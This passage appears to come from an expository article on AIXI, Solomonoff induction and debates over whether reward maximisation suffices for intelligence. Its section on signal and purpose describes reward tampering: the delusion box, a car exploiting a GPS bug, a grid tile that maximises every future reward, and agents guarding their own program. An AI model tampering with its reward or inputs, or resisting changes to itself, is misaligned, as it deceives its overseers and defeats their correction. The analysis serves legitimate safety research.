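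Rewards also arrive at different times, so someone must decide how to add them up. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000 steps they are about 900 and 936, so the explorer is ahead. A common solution is to multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.42. The choice of γ is part of the goal, because it determines how patient the agent should be. Legg and Hutter avoid this choice by allowing only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.

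### The reward hypothesis and "Reward is enough"

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if the hypothesis is true, then under McCarthy's goal-based definition of intelligence, researchers could build AI by solving a single problem, *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from experience to maximise reward.

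Silver, Sutton and colleagues made a different claim, that intelligence and its associated abilities arise because they help an agent maximise reward. They give the example of a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry. To eat well in a real forest, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Perception, planning, memory and social intelligence don't need separate rewards. Silver and colleagues also argue that the choice of reward may hardly matter in a rich enough environment. An agent that earned +1 for every round pebble it collected might eventually learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery or found a pebble-collecting company.

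Hutter claims that most facets of intelligence maximise some utility function, which may differ for each facet. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that one can always construct a reward to induce a chosen behaviour, but they propose a bolder hypothesis, that one simple reward can produce many abilities that nobody specified. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a board game, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. In Go it discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defence, and in chess the same method produced a different set of skills.

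The argument is convincing for an agent that already maximises reward, since such an agent must have whatever abilities the reward requires. Silver and colleagues conjecture that a machine could learn these abilities from reward, but they don't guarantee that it would do so in a reasonable time, and board games are far simpler than a forest. Text predictors such as GPT-3 also show that reward is not the only way to acquire these abilities. Silver and colleagues thought that learning from human data might reproduce human abilities, but would be limited in discovering better behaviour than the data contained.

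### One number or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object to the assumption that the reward is a scalar, or single number. They agree that a scalar is enough for some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but argue that most real decisions involve several conflicting objectives. They would therefore give the agent a vector, with a separate number for each objective.

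Silver and colleagues had replied in advance that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighting makes some reasonable compromises unreachable. For example, suppose a self-driving taxi can use one of three driving styles:

| Style | Safety | Speed | Weighted score (weight w on safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 10w |
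| Fast | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Whatever w is, either the cautious or the fast style scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the balanced style win. A designer who prefers the balanced style could, for example, use the lower of the two scores as the reward, which is 4 for the balanced style and 0 for the others. That reward is still a single number, so the example is an argument against weighted sums, not against scalar rewards in general.

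Strict priorities are harder to express. Suppose the safer option always ranks higher, and speed matters only between equally safe options. If safety and speed can both vary continuously, this ranking cannot be reproduced by giving each option a single number.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an animal has separate drives for food, water, company and the avoidance of pain. Even its intake of salt depends on several signals, including taste and the concentration of the blood. The relative value of these also changes, since water is worth more to a thirsty animal. AIXI can accommodate these changes because its rewards may depend on the whole history, so a drink can earn more after a day without water.

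A further argument is that an agent with separate rewards can learn about every objective at once and adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas an agent that sees only the total cannot. This argument is again weaker against AIXI than it seems, because AIXI also receives observations, and the observations can include information about each objective. Vamplew and colleagues also find the pebble collector alarming, and compare it to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. This is a reason not to build such an agent, but it does not settle whether the agent would be intelligent.

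### When a preference is a sum of rewards

Bowling and colleagues set out to determine exactly which goals satisfy the reward hypothesis. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already identified the conditions under which such preferences amount to maximising expected utility. There are four:

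- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, you prefer one or are indifferent. You cannot refuse to compare them, as some people might refuse to compare justice with mercy.
- *Transitivity*: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you also prefer A to C. The person who paid three pennies to end up with the same cup of tea violates this condition.
- *Independence*: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, however biased the coin is.
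- *Continuity*: if you rank the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate third, some bias of the coin would make you indifferent between a certain banana and a toss between the other two.

If preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u for which the preferred gamble always has the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

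The conditions exclude some goals that people actually have. Strict priority for safety violates continuity, because no amount of time saved would justify even a one-in-a-billion risk of an accident. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate independence. For instance, a taxi company might want to earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use within an allowance. Plan A earns 1 and uses exactly the allowance. Plan B earns 3 but exceeds the allowance by 1, so the company prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and stays 1 below the allowance. A fair coin toss between B and C stays within the allowance on average and earns 1.5 on average, while a toss between A and C earns only 0.5. The company therefore prefers the toss that includes B, even though it prefers A to B and C is the same in both tosses.

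Psychologists have found that people's choices often violate these conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is distinct from the goal itself. On this view, people's mistakes are not evidence against the hypothesis, but the taxi company's policy is not obviously a mistake.

If a goal does have a utility function over histories, turning it into rewards is easy. After each step, pay the agent the amount by which its utility has just changed:

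rₜ = u(hₜ) − u(hₜ₋₁),

where hₜ is the history up to step t. When the rewards are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel, leaving u(hₙ) − u(h₀), the utility of the final history minus a constant. Suppose the goal is to win at least two rounds of the Two Coins Game, with utility 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent then receives a reward of 1 for its second win and 0 at every other step.

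However, whoever pays this reward has to remember earlier wins. Practical reinforcement learning usually relies on a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. For such a reward to exist, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. If A and B are possible continuations and t·A means that step t happens before A, the condition in terms of utility is

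u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

In words, an earlier step may change the differences between possible continuations only by shrinking them all by the same factor. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when a Markov reward and a discount factor γ(t) can express them. If γ(t) is always 1, the agent maximises its total reward. If it is a constant below 1, later rewards count for less. They also wrote a version of the proof in the proof checker Lean.

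The goal of winning twice fails this test. Let A be a win and B a loss. Neither achieves the goal on its own, so u(A) − u(B) = 0. After an earlier win, A achieves the goal and B does not, so the difference becomes 1, which cannot be obtained by multiplying 0 by any factor.

### A task that no state-based reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the same limitation from the designer's side. A designer, Alice, chooses rewards meant to lead a learner, Bob, to perform a task she has in mind. The rewards may depend on the current state and Bob's action, but not on anything earlier. In one of the paper's examples, Bob has to take a different action in each of two states, but it does not matter which action he takes in which state.

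To see why no such reward works, suppose Bob alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. Let R₁ and B₁ be the rewards for pressing red and blue in the first room, and R₂ and B₂ those in the second. One visit to each room earns Bob R₁ + B₂ or B₁ + R₂ if he follows Alice's wishes, and R₁ + R₂ or B₁ + B₂ if he does not. The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, R₁ + B₁ + R₂ + B₂, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

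AIXI does not have this problem, because in Legg and Hutter's framework the probability of each reward may depend on the entire history. The environment can withhold Bob's reward in the second room unless he pressed the other colour in the first. Abel and colleagues chose not to study such rewards, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning from them may be impractical. This matters much less for the theory than for an engineer, because AIXI has unlimited computation.

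Another of their examples is a problem for AIXI too. Suppose Alice cares what Bob would do in a room he never enters. Two policies that differ only in that room produce the same histories, so no reward can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that goals concern histories. The assumption is reasonable for most tasks, but someone might well care how a machine would act in an emergency that never occurs.

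These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 tasks for each setting. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express at least one of the tasks. They also devised efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. However, even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so Alice may need to know which environment Bob will be in.

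*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of acceptable deterministic policies (those that never choose at random) can be characterised by some vector of Markov rewards. For Markov rewards, this supports Vamplew and colleagues. Bowling and colleagues note that the extra flexibility of a vector means violating at least one of their five conditions.

### When the signal and the purpose come apart

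All these results assume that the designer chose the reward well and that the agent receives it as intended. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives the example of a robot whose designers want it to explore. If they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, it will soon discover that it can do both perfectly by driving in circles. A better reward might correct this, but the problem is more serious if the agent can influence the reward signal itself.

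Legg and Hutter admit that "reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment", and that the universe itself does not define rewards for particular agents. In people this interpretation is internal, as when touching something hot causes pain. This suggests placing the reward inside the agent, but an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time. Legg and Hutter compare this to taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, though in their formal theory the environment sends the rewards.

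An agent can still control a reward that comes from outside it. Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device that all the agent's inputs pass through. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The program can leave the inputs unchanged or replace them with anything the agent likes.

An agent that maximises reward will program the box to show the highest possible reward, 1. Let p be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not. Not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once

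p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

With r̄ = 0.5, the agent only needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists. AIXI is a special case of this agent. It would still receive accurate observations, because it only needs to falsify the reward.

Ring and Orseau considered three other agents like AIXI but with different utility functions. An agent with a built-in goal, which judges success by its observations, would use the box to produce observations that show success. An agent that tries to predict its inputs would use the box to make them monotonous. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because inputs it wrote itself cannot teach it about the world outside. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cautions that these arguments, though formal in style, are not complete proofs, and proposes instead that an agent calculate utility from its model of the environment.

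Building in the goal therefore does not solve the problem if the agent still judges success by its inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes tampering with the mechanism that computes the reward from tampering with the information that reaches it. A self-driving car would be tampering with the information if it found a bug in its GPS receiver that made it appear to have arrived, and used the bug instead of driving there.

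The software demo *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a simple version of the problem, a grid world with a tile that lets the agent replace every future reward with about 10¹⁶, the largest number feasible in the program. For an agent that maximises reward, going to the tile is rational almost by definition. Legg and Hutter's measure would count this as a success, because the measure adds up the rewards the agent receives, whatever the designer intended.

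Such an agent would not necessarily become passive. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can read and rewrite the agent's program. They argued that, in a simplified case, the best reward-maximising agent with access to the box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact. The reward-maximising agent already has the maximum reward, and only a change to its program can take that away.

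### AIXI with other utility functions

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) generalises AIXI so that it no longer needs a reward. The generalised agent has the same kind of beliefs as AIXI but maximises the expected value of a utility function over histories, which its designer can choose. The environment can send observations without rewards. One motive for the change was safety, because maximising reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. Another was that the leading AI systems now learn mainly by predicting text.

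The generalisation changes the source of the number the agent maximises more than it changes which goals are possible, because an observer who knew the utility function could always give the agent the changes in utility as rewards, using the subtraction described above. With a built-in function, there is no separate reward signal for the agent to seize. But the function still depends on the agent's observations, so an agent whose goal is to observe a clean kitchen could use a delusion box as easily as one whose goal is reward.

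Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, though not in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. A long enough beginning of a history must determine its utility as precisely as one likes, so events in the very distant future can make almost no difference. Without this requirement, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function.

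They also had to decide how to value histories that break off. AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are programs, and some of them stop producing observations. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI cannot exclude them. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. If a hypothesis gives two observations a probability of 0.3 each and allows no others, the remaining 0.4 is missing. Mathematicians call this missing probability the *semimeasure loss*.

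The usual interpretation is that the agent has a 40% chance of dying, meaning that its interaction with the environment ends. The designer must then assign a utility to the shortened history. Ordinary AIXI counts only the rewards received up to that point.

Wyeth and Hutter propose that one can equally regard the missing probability as ignorance. The history continues, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how, so the 0.4 may be divided in any way among the possible continuations. They then calculate expected utility with a *Choquet integral*, a method from the theory of imprecise probabilities that here assumes the worst possible division. Suppose the two observations lead to utilities of 10 and 4, and no continuation is worse than 4. The expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8. If the missing probability instead means death, and the shortened history has utility 0, the expected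 utility is 4.2.

For ordinary AIXI, the two methods agree if rewards are never negative and can be zero, because the worst continuation then brings no further reward, just as death does. They can disagree if every reward is positive. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 earns 1, and action 2 earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward counts for half its value at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on.

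| Policy | Missing probability as death | Missing probability as ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, the safe action is better. If it is interpreted as ignorance, the agent earns at least 1 at every step, because 1 is the smallest possible reward, and always taking the risky action is better than always taking the safe one. Whether the agent takes risks therefore depends on how its designer interprets the missing probability.

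Negative rewards cause another problem for the death interpretation. If an agent can only receive negative rewards, dying early is its best outcome, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter found earlier that such agents can be suicidal. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also concede that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

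## How AIXI works

AIXI maximises its expected reward, so it needs probabilities for what will happen next in an environment it knows nothing about. Hutter first describes an agent that already has the right probabilities, then replaces them in the same formula with general-purpose probabilities from Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

### Acting in a known environment

Hutter calls the agent with the right probabilities AIμ, where μ (mu) stands for the true environment. AIμ plans by working backwards from its horizon.

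In a variant of the Two Coins Game, each coin lands heads 60% of the time. The player knows this, and may pay 10 cents to look at one coin before guessing. If that coin shows heads, the best guess is 2, and if it shows tails, the best guess is 1. Either guess then wins with probability 0.6, so a player who looks wins 60 cents on average, or 50 cents after paying to look. A player who doesn't look should guess 1, which wins 48 cents on average, so looking is better by 2 cents.

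The calculation takes a maximum wherever the player chooses and an average wherever the environment responds, in the order these happen. The order matters because choosing the best guess separately for each way both coins could fall would give the player a guaranteed dollar, as though the player could see both coins before guessing.

For the general case, let V(h) be the most reward that AIμ can expect after history h. In Hutter's version the agent moves first, so each step consists of an action followed by an observation and a reward, which together make up a *percept*. Then

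V(h) = max(a) Σ(o, r) μ(o, r | h, a) · [r + V(h a o r)],

where the parentheses after max and Σ show what each ranges over. The term μ(o, r | h, a) is the probability of observation o and reward r if the agent takes action a after history h. Beyond the horizon, V is zero. Richard Bellman published an equation of this kind in the 1950s, and computer scientists call the procedure *expectimax*, because it alternates expectations and maxima.

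The agent has to add up all the rewards within its horizon. In chess, where the only reward comes at the end of a game, an agent that considered only the next reward would play very badly. Hutter thinks it would still play very badly if it also got rewards for the number of pieces on the board.

Most textbook methods for reinforcement learning assume that the agent keeps returning to the same situations. AIμ treats the entire history as its situation, so no situation ever occurs twice. This suits the agents Hutter has in mind, which might receive camera images of about 2¹⁶ bits each over a lifetime of about 2³² steps. Such an agent will see only a tiny fraction of the possible images and rarely see the same one twice, so it cannot learn simply by counting what happened after the same image in the past. There is also no obvious universal rule for which images count as similar.

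AIμ does not need to learn the environment, because it starts with μ. Hutter points out that μ may describe either real chance, as in coin tosses, or somebody's uncertainty about a deterministic environment. The formula is the same in both cases, so an agent without the true probabilities can use its own degrees of belief, provided it has some reasonable way to choose them.

### The universal prior

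Solomonoff worked on a simpler problem, predicting the next symbol in a sequence that the predictor cannot influence. His solution combines several older ideas. Epicurus taught that one should keep every explanation that is consistent with the observations. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest of them. Bayes' rule specifies how to change the probability of each explanation as evidence comes in, but not the probabilities to start from. Solomonoff needed a measure of simplicity to set those.

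That measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on the reference machine. With U for the reference machine and ℓ(p) for the length of a program p, the complexity of a string x is

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }.

A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a few words are enough to describe it. A typical series of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to describe it is to list the tosses. The choice of reference machine changes the complexity K by at most a constant.

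*An Introduction to AIXI* compares two strings of twelve digits. The Python command print("0"\*12) produces the first, 000000000000. The second, 101000101000, is 101000 written twice, so print("101000"\*2) is slightly shorter than print("101000101000"), although the post presents the string as having no convenient shortcut. Such patterns are easy to miss. Finding a short program for a string shows that it is simple, but no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string.

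To turn complexity into probability, imagine choosing a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The tosses will spell out a particular program of 10 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and each extra bit halves the probability. Solomonoff's *universal prior*, written ξ (xi), is the probability that the output of a program chosen in this way begins with x:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

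Following Epicurus and Occam respectively, the sum includes both long and short programs but gives the short ones more weight. The shortest program for x alone contributes 2^(−K(x)), so ξ(x) is at least that large.

AIXI learns by eliminating programs that contradict its observations. Suppose that only two programs were consistent with the sequence 010101: a 10-bit program that prints 01 forever, and a 16-bit program that prints 01 three times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight of the longer one, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 64/65, or about 98%. If a 1 comes instead, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one receives all the weight. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any finite sequence, but the principle is the same.

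The universal prior also covers random sources. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish programs that compute a fixed output from *samplers*, which keep reading coin tosses from the input and use them to generate random output. The simplest sampler copies each toss to its output. A particular series of n results then requires n more bits of input, so it gets 2⁻ⁿ of the sampler's weight, which is the probability that a fair coin produces that series.

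Troiani and Murfet prove that some of these samplers approximate a statistician's probabilities. A statistician who knew that the data came from a biased coin, but not how biased it was, would spread probability over the possible biases and update it after each toss. For any computable model of this kind that meets a few technical conditions, they construct a single sampler whose probabilities match the statistician's to within a factor of about 5, however long the data. The universal prior includes this sampler among its programs, so the statistician's advantage from knowing the right kind of model, measured in bits, is at most a constant that doesn't depend on the amount of data.

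### Solomonoff's bound

Solomonoff proved that, even in a complicated world, a preference for short programs adds only a finite total error to the predictions if some program can compute the probabilities of the source. The proof is short for a source that involves no chance, such as the binary digits of π.

Let aₜ be the probability that the universal prior gives to the correct symbol at step t, just before it appears. A perfect prediction has aₜ = 1, so 1 − aₜ measures the error. For every number a between 0 and 1,

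(1 − a)² ≤ −½ ln a.

Adding this up over all steps gives −½ times the logarithm of the product a₁a₂a₃…, and this product is the prior probability of the whole sequence. That probability is at least 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the sequence. Therefore

Σ (1 − aₜ)² ≤ ½ ln 2 · K ≈ 0.35 K.

If a program of 1,000 bits can compute the digits of π, the predictor's squared errors add up to at most 347 over the infinite sequence. Each step at which the predictor gives the correct digit a probability below ½ adds more than ¼ to this total, so there can be at most 1,386 such steps. After enough digits, the predictor always gives the correct next digit a probability close to 1.

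For random sources, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities have an expected total of at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ), plus a constant. Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. Hutter also compares the number of wrong guesses with that of a predictor who knows the true probabilities. If the informed predictor expects E errors, the universal predictor expects at most

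2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2 √(E · ln 2 · K(μ))

more. With a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the informed predictor always says heads and is wrong about 2,000 times in 10,000 tosses. If it takes 100 bits to describe the coin, the universal predictor makes at most about 880 additional errors, or 8.8% of the tosses. In a million tosses the limit is about 7,600, or less than 0.8%.

Hutter considers the problem of prediction solved, apart from the computing time. The result is impressive because the predictor needs no prior information about the source. But it requires the source to be computable, and the limit on the predictor's total error is of little practical use if K(μ) is far larger than the number of predictions anyone will make.

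### The AIXI equation

To get from prediction to action, Hutter lets the programs read the agent's actions. Each program q is now a possible environment. It receives the actions a₁, a₂, … as input and prints percepts as output, and its weight is again 2^(−ℓ(q)). He then replaces μ in the formula for AIμ with these weights. At step k of a lifetime of m steps, the resulting agent takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

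The equation is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. Choose a possible future, which means a series of actions and percepts from now until step m, and attach it to the actual history.
2. Run every program q on the reference machine U with these actions as input. Keep the programs that print exactly the percepts in the history and in the chosen future.
3. Add up the weights of these programs. The sum shows how probable the future is compared with others.
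4. Multiply it by the total reward in that future, rₖ + … + rₘ.
5. Do this for all possible futures. Then start at step m and work backwards, adding up over percepts and maximising over actions as AIμ does. The expression "arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum, and AIXI takes that action.

The environment responds with a percept, which AIXI adds to the history before repeating the calculation. AIXI has no separate procedure for learning. A program that would have printed anything other than the actual percept fails the test in step 2, both now and at all later times. The weights of the remaining programs don't add up to 1, but rescaling them to do so would not change which action is best.

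Hutter also gives an equivalent description that is easier to use by hand. For every policy, AIXI works out the total reward the policy would get from interacting with each program that fits the history, multiplies each total by that program's weight, and adds up the results. It then follows the policy with the highest sum.

Hutter's first reports on the model came from IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) derives the model in a few pages and calls it AIξ, after the universal prior ξ. The name AIXI spells out the Greek letter. Hutter followed this paper with a book in 2005 and a textbook with David Quarel and Elliot Catt in 2024. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives a definition even shorter than the equation. It represents the agent's beliefs as a mixture of environments, weighted by their prior probabilities,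 and defines AIXI as the policy that maximises expected reward under those beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares AIXI to an ideal scientist, who starts by treating every environment as possible and narrows them down as data arrive. The comparison fits how AIXI forms beliefs but not its goal, because the truth matters to AIXI only where it affects its rewards.

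Solomonoff's bound also holds for the new prior, so AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment. However, this covers only predictions about the results of actions it takes. Someone who always orders the same dish at a restaurant will learn how it tastes but may remain wrong about the rest of the menu. Whether AIXI learns what it needs to know therefore depends on which actions it tries.

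### An example with two buttons

Suppose that an agent has two buttons, L and R, and that only two programs are possible:

| Program | Length | Reward for L | Reward for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 4 bits | 0.5 | 1 |

Programs A and B have weights of 1/8 and 1/16. Dividing each weight by the total gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3. Pressing L gives the same reward under both programs, so the agent learns nothing from it about which one is correct. The agent can find out by pressing R once.

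If the agent has only one press, L is worth 0.5 and R is worth 1/3, so it presses L. With two presses, it can earn 1 by pressing L twice. If it starts with R instead, there is a 1/3 chance that it gets 1, learns that B is true and presses R again, for a total of 2. There is a 2/3 chance that it gets nothing, learns that A is true and presses L, for a total of 0.5. The expected total is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for pressing L twice.

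With three presses, starting with R leads to a total of 3 under B and 1 under A. The expected total is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.67, compared with 1.5 for pressing L three times. The agent now presses R, although R still has the lower expected reward on the next press.

| Presses | Press L every time | Press R first, then the better button | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | L |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Either |
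| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 | R |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.33 | R |

Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually need an explicit rule for exploring, such as an occasional random action or a bonus for novelty, but AIXI has no such rule. It values information only if the information is likely to lead to more reward, which Genewein and colleagues stress is different from a novelty bonus. If a third button displayed random pictures and gave no reward, an agent with a novelty bonus might press it forever, because every picture would be new. AIXI would have no reason to press it unless it expected the pictures to contain clues about reward.

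The amount of exploration depends on the prior. If B is d bits longer than A, its probability is 1/(2ᵈ + 1), and by the same arithmetic the agent tries R only if it has more than 2ᵈ presses left. In the example d is 1, so it needs more than two presses. If B were 10 bits longer, it would need more than 1,024, and with fewer it would press only L and never find out what R does. Pressing only L is a sensible use of limited time if simple environments really are more probable, but if B is true, the agent misses out on a lot of reward.

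The button problem would be harder for the real AIXI, because it could not reduce the possibilities to two. In one program, R gives no reward until the fifth press. In another, pressing R disables L. All of these programs have some weight, so a single press would not show which one is correct, although it would usually shift most of the weight to simple programs that match what happened.

### How far to look ahead

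The example also shows that the horizon can determine the action. Hutter calls AIXI free of parameters except for the horizon, which he regards as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. If the agent will run for a known number of steps, that number is the natural horizon. Usually nobody knows the number, because how long people run a system depends on how well it works.

Discounting avoids a sudden cut-off but introduces its own time scale. With a discount factor of 0.95, for instance, rewards much more than 20 steps ahead have little influence. Hutter also considers a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age. He remarks that people seem to behave a little like this, because a k-year-old person seldom plans more than about k years ahead. He is uncomfortable with building such a limit into the theory from the start.

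An agent with an unlimited horizon can postpone its reward forever, as with the button that gives more reward the longer the agent waits. In Hutter's example, an agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday, and only the holidays bring reward. If it has 110 days to live, the best plan is to work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only about 73 days of holiday. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, it should work for the first 100. The longer the lifetime, the later the holiday should begin, so an immortal agent never takes one.

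AIμ fails in this example just as AIXI does, so the universal prior is not the cause. Hutter was unsure how much the horizon matters in general. He thought it might be enough to choose a horizon that is extremely large but simple to describe, such as 2 to the power of 2¹⁶.

### Turning other problems into reward tasks

Hutter supported his claim that the facets of intelligence maximise some utility function by translating several standard problems of AI into the agent framework. For each one, he specifies what counts as an action and what earns a reward:

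| Problem | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence prediction | A guess at the next symbol | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
| Board games | A move | 1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss, at the end of the game |
| Function minimisation | An input to try | The function's value with a minus sign |
| Supervised learning | An answer to a question | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |

The translation works well if the agent knows the true probabilities. Hutter proves that in sequence prediction, AIμ makes the same guesses as the best possible predictor. It gains nothing from looking more than one step ahead, because its guesses affect neither the sequence nor what it learns. He also proves that against a perfect opponent in a game such as chess, AIμ plays the *minimax* strategy, choosing the move whose worst possible outcome is best.

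AIXI has to learn the rules as well, and much less is known about how fast it does so. Even simple prediction is more complicated for AIXI than for an ordinary universal predictor, because AIXI also has to consider programs in which its own guesses change what comes next. Hutter could prove only that an agent looking one step ahead makes at most on the order of 2ᴷ errors on a computable sequence of complexity K. If K is 20, this limit is about a million errors, compared with about 28 for the universal predictor. He strongly suspected that AIXI does far better, since he could not construct a sequence on which it makes more than a fixed multiple of K errors. In his 2012 overview, Hutter still described the rigorous results on AIXI as a predictor as weak and limited.

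Hutter expects AIXI to be able to learn chess purely from wins and losses, but not in one game, because the only informative reward comes at the end. AIXI would make illegal moves at first, and would learn the rules of movement quickly if each illegal move lost the game at once. It would then learn to avoid positions that lead to defeat, so its games would last longer. Eventually it would win by luck, or guess from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent might be good. From then on it would play perfectly. It could even do better than a minimax player against a weak opponent by learning and exploiting the opponent's habits.

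This account is plausible but informal, as Hutter acknowledges. He also acknowledges that learning from the final result alone may take too long for complex games. A teacher could help by rating each move as good or bad. The ratings would convey the most information if about half the moves were rated good, so the teacher should raise the standard as the agent improves.

Function minimisation means finding the input that makes some quantity as small as possible. Hutter's examples include the shortest route through a set of towns, the cheapest way to build a car, and a molecule that tastes as much like strawberries as possible. The problem shows why an agent sometimes has to try an option that looks worse. Suppose there are two inputs, 0 and 1, and the function's value for each is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The agent tries 0 and gets 2. The expected value for 1 is 2.5, so an agent that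 considers only the next step will choose 0 forever.

An agent that looks further ahead also considers how it could use the information. After trying 1, it can continue with the better of the two inputs, whose value will be 1.75 on average. With n tries left, trying 1 first has an expected total of 2.5 + 1.75(n − 1), compared with 2n for staying with 0. Trying 1 is worthwhile if n is at least 4. Hutter proved that a version of AIXI specialised for this problem will try every input if there are finitely many and the horizon is long enough.

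Someone still has to decide exactly what the agent should minimise. If the values of all its attempts are added up, every bad attempt counts against the agent. If only the last or best attempt counts, it can experiment more freely. Hutter notes that the differences between these goals are subtle and important. He also warns that the translation doesn't solve problems that are hard only because they take a lot of computation. To find the shortest route through a set of towns, for example, AIμ checks every route before its first action, which can take too long to be practical.

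*Supervised learning*, in which a teacher presents examples with the correct answers, seems to fit the framework least well, because most of the information comes from the examples and not from rewards. A parent who points and says "this is a tree" isn't rewarding the child. Hutter treats the examples as observations. Sometimes the answer is missing, and the agent earns a reward by supplying it.

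Hutter argues that AIXI would learn to use the examples although its formula contains nothing about teaching. Suppose the rule connecting questions with answers takes 1,000 bits to describe. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, so learning the rule from rewards alone would take at least about 1,000 answers, and probably many more, because nearly all the early ones would be wrong. But a program that contains the rule can describe a long series of examples more briefly than a program that lists them. Such programs therefore come to dominate AIXI's beliefs before it has received any reward. It then needs only a few bits of information from the rewards to learn that it should fill the gaps using the same rule. The argument rests on some simplifying assumptions, but it explains how an agent that maximises only reward could learn mostly from other observations.

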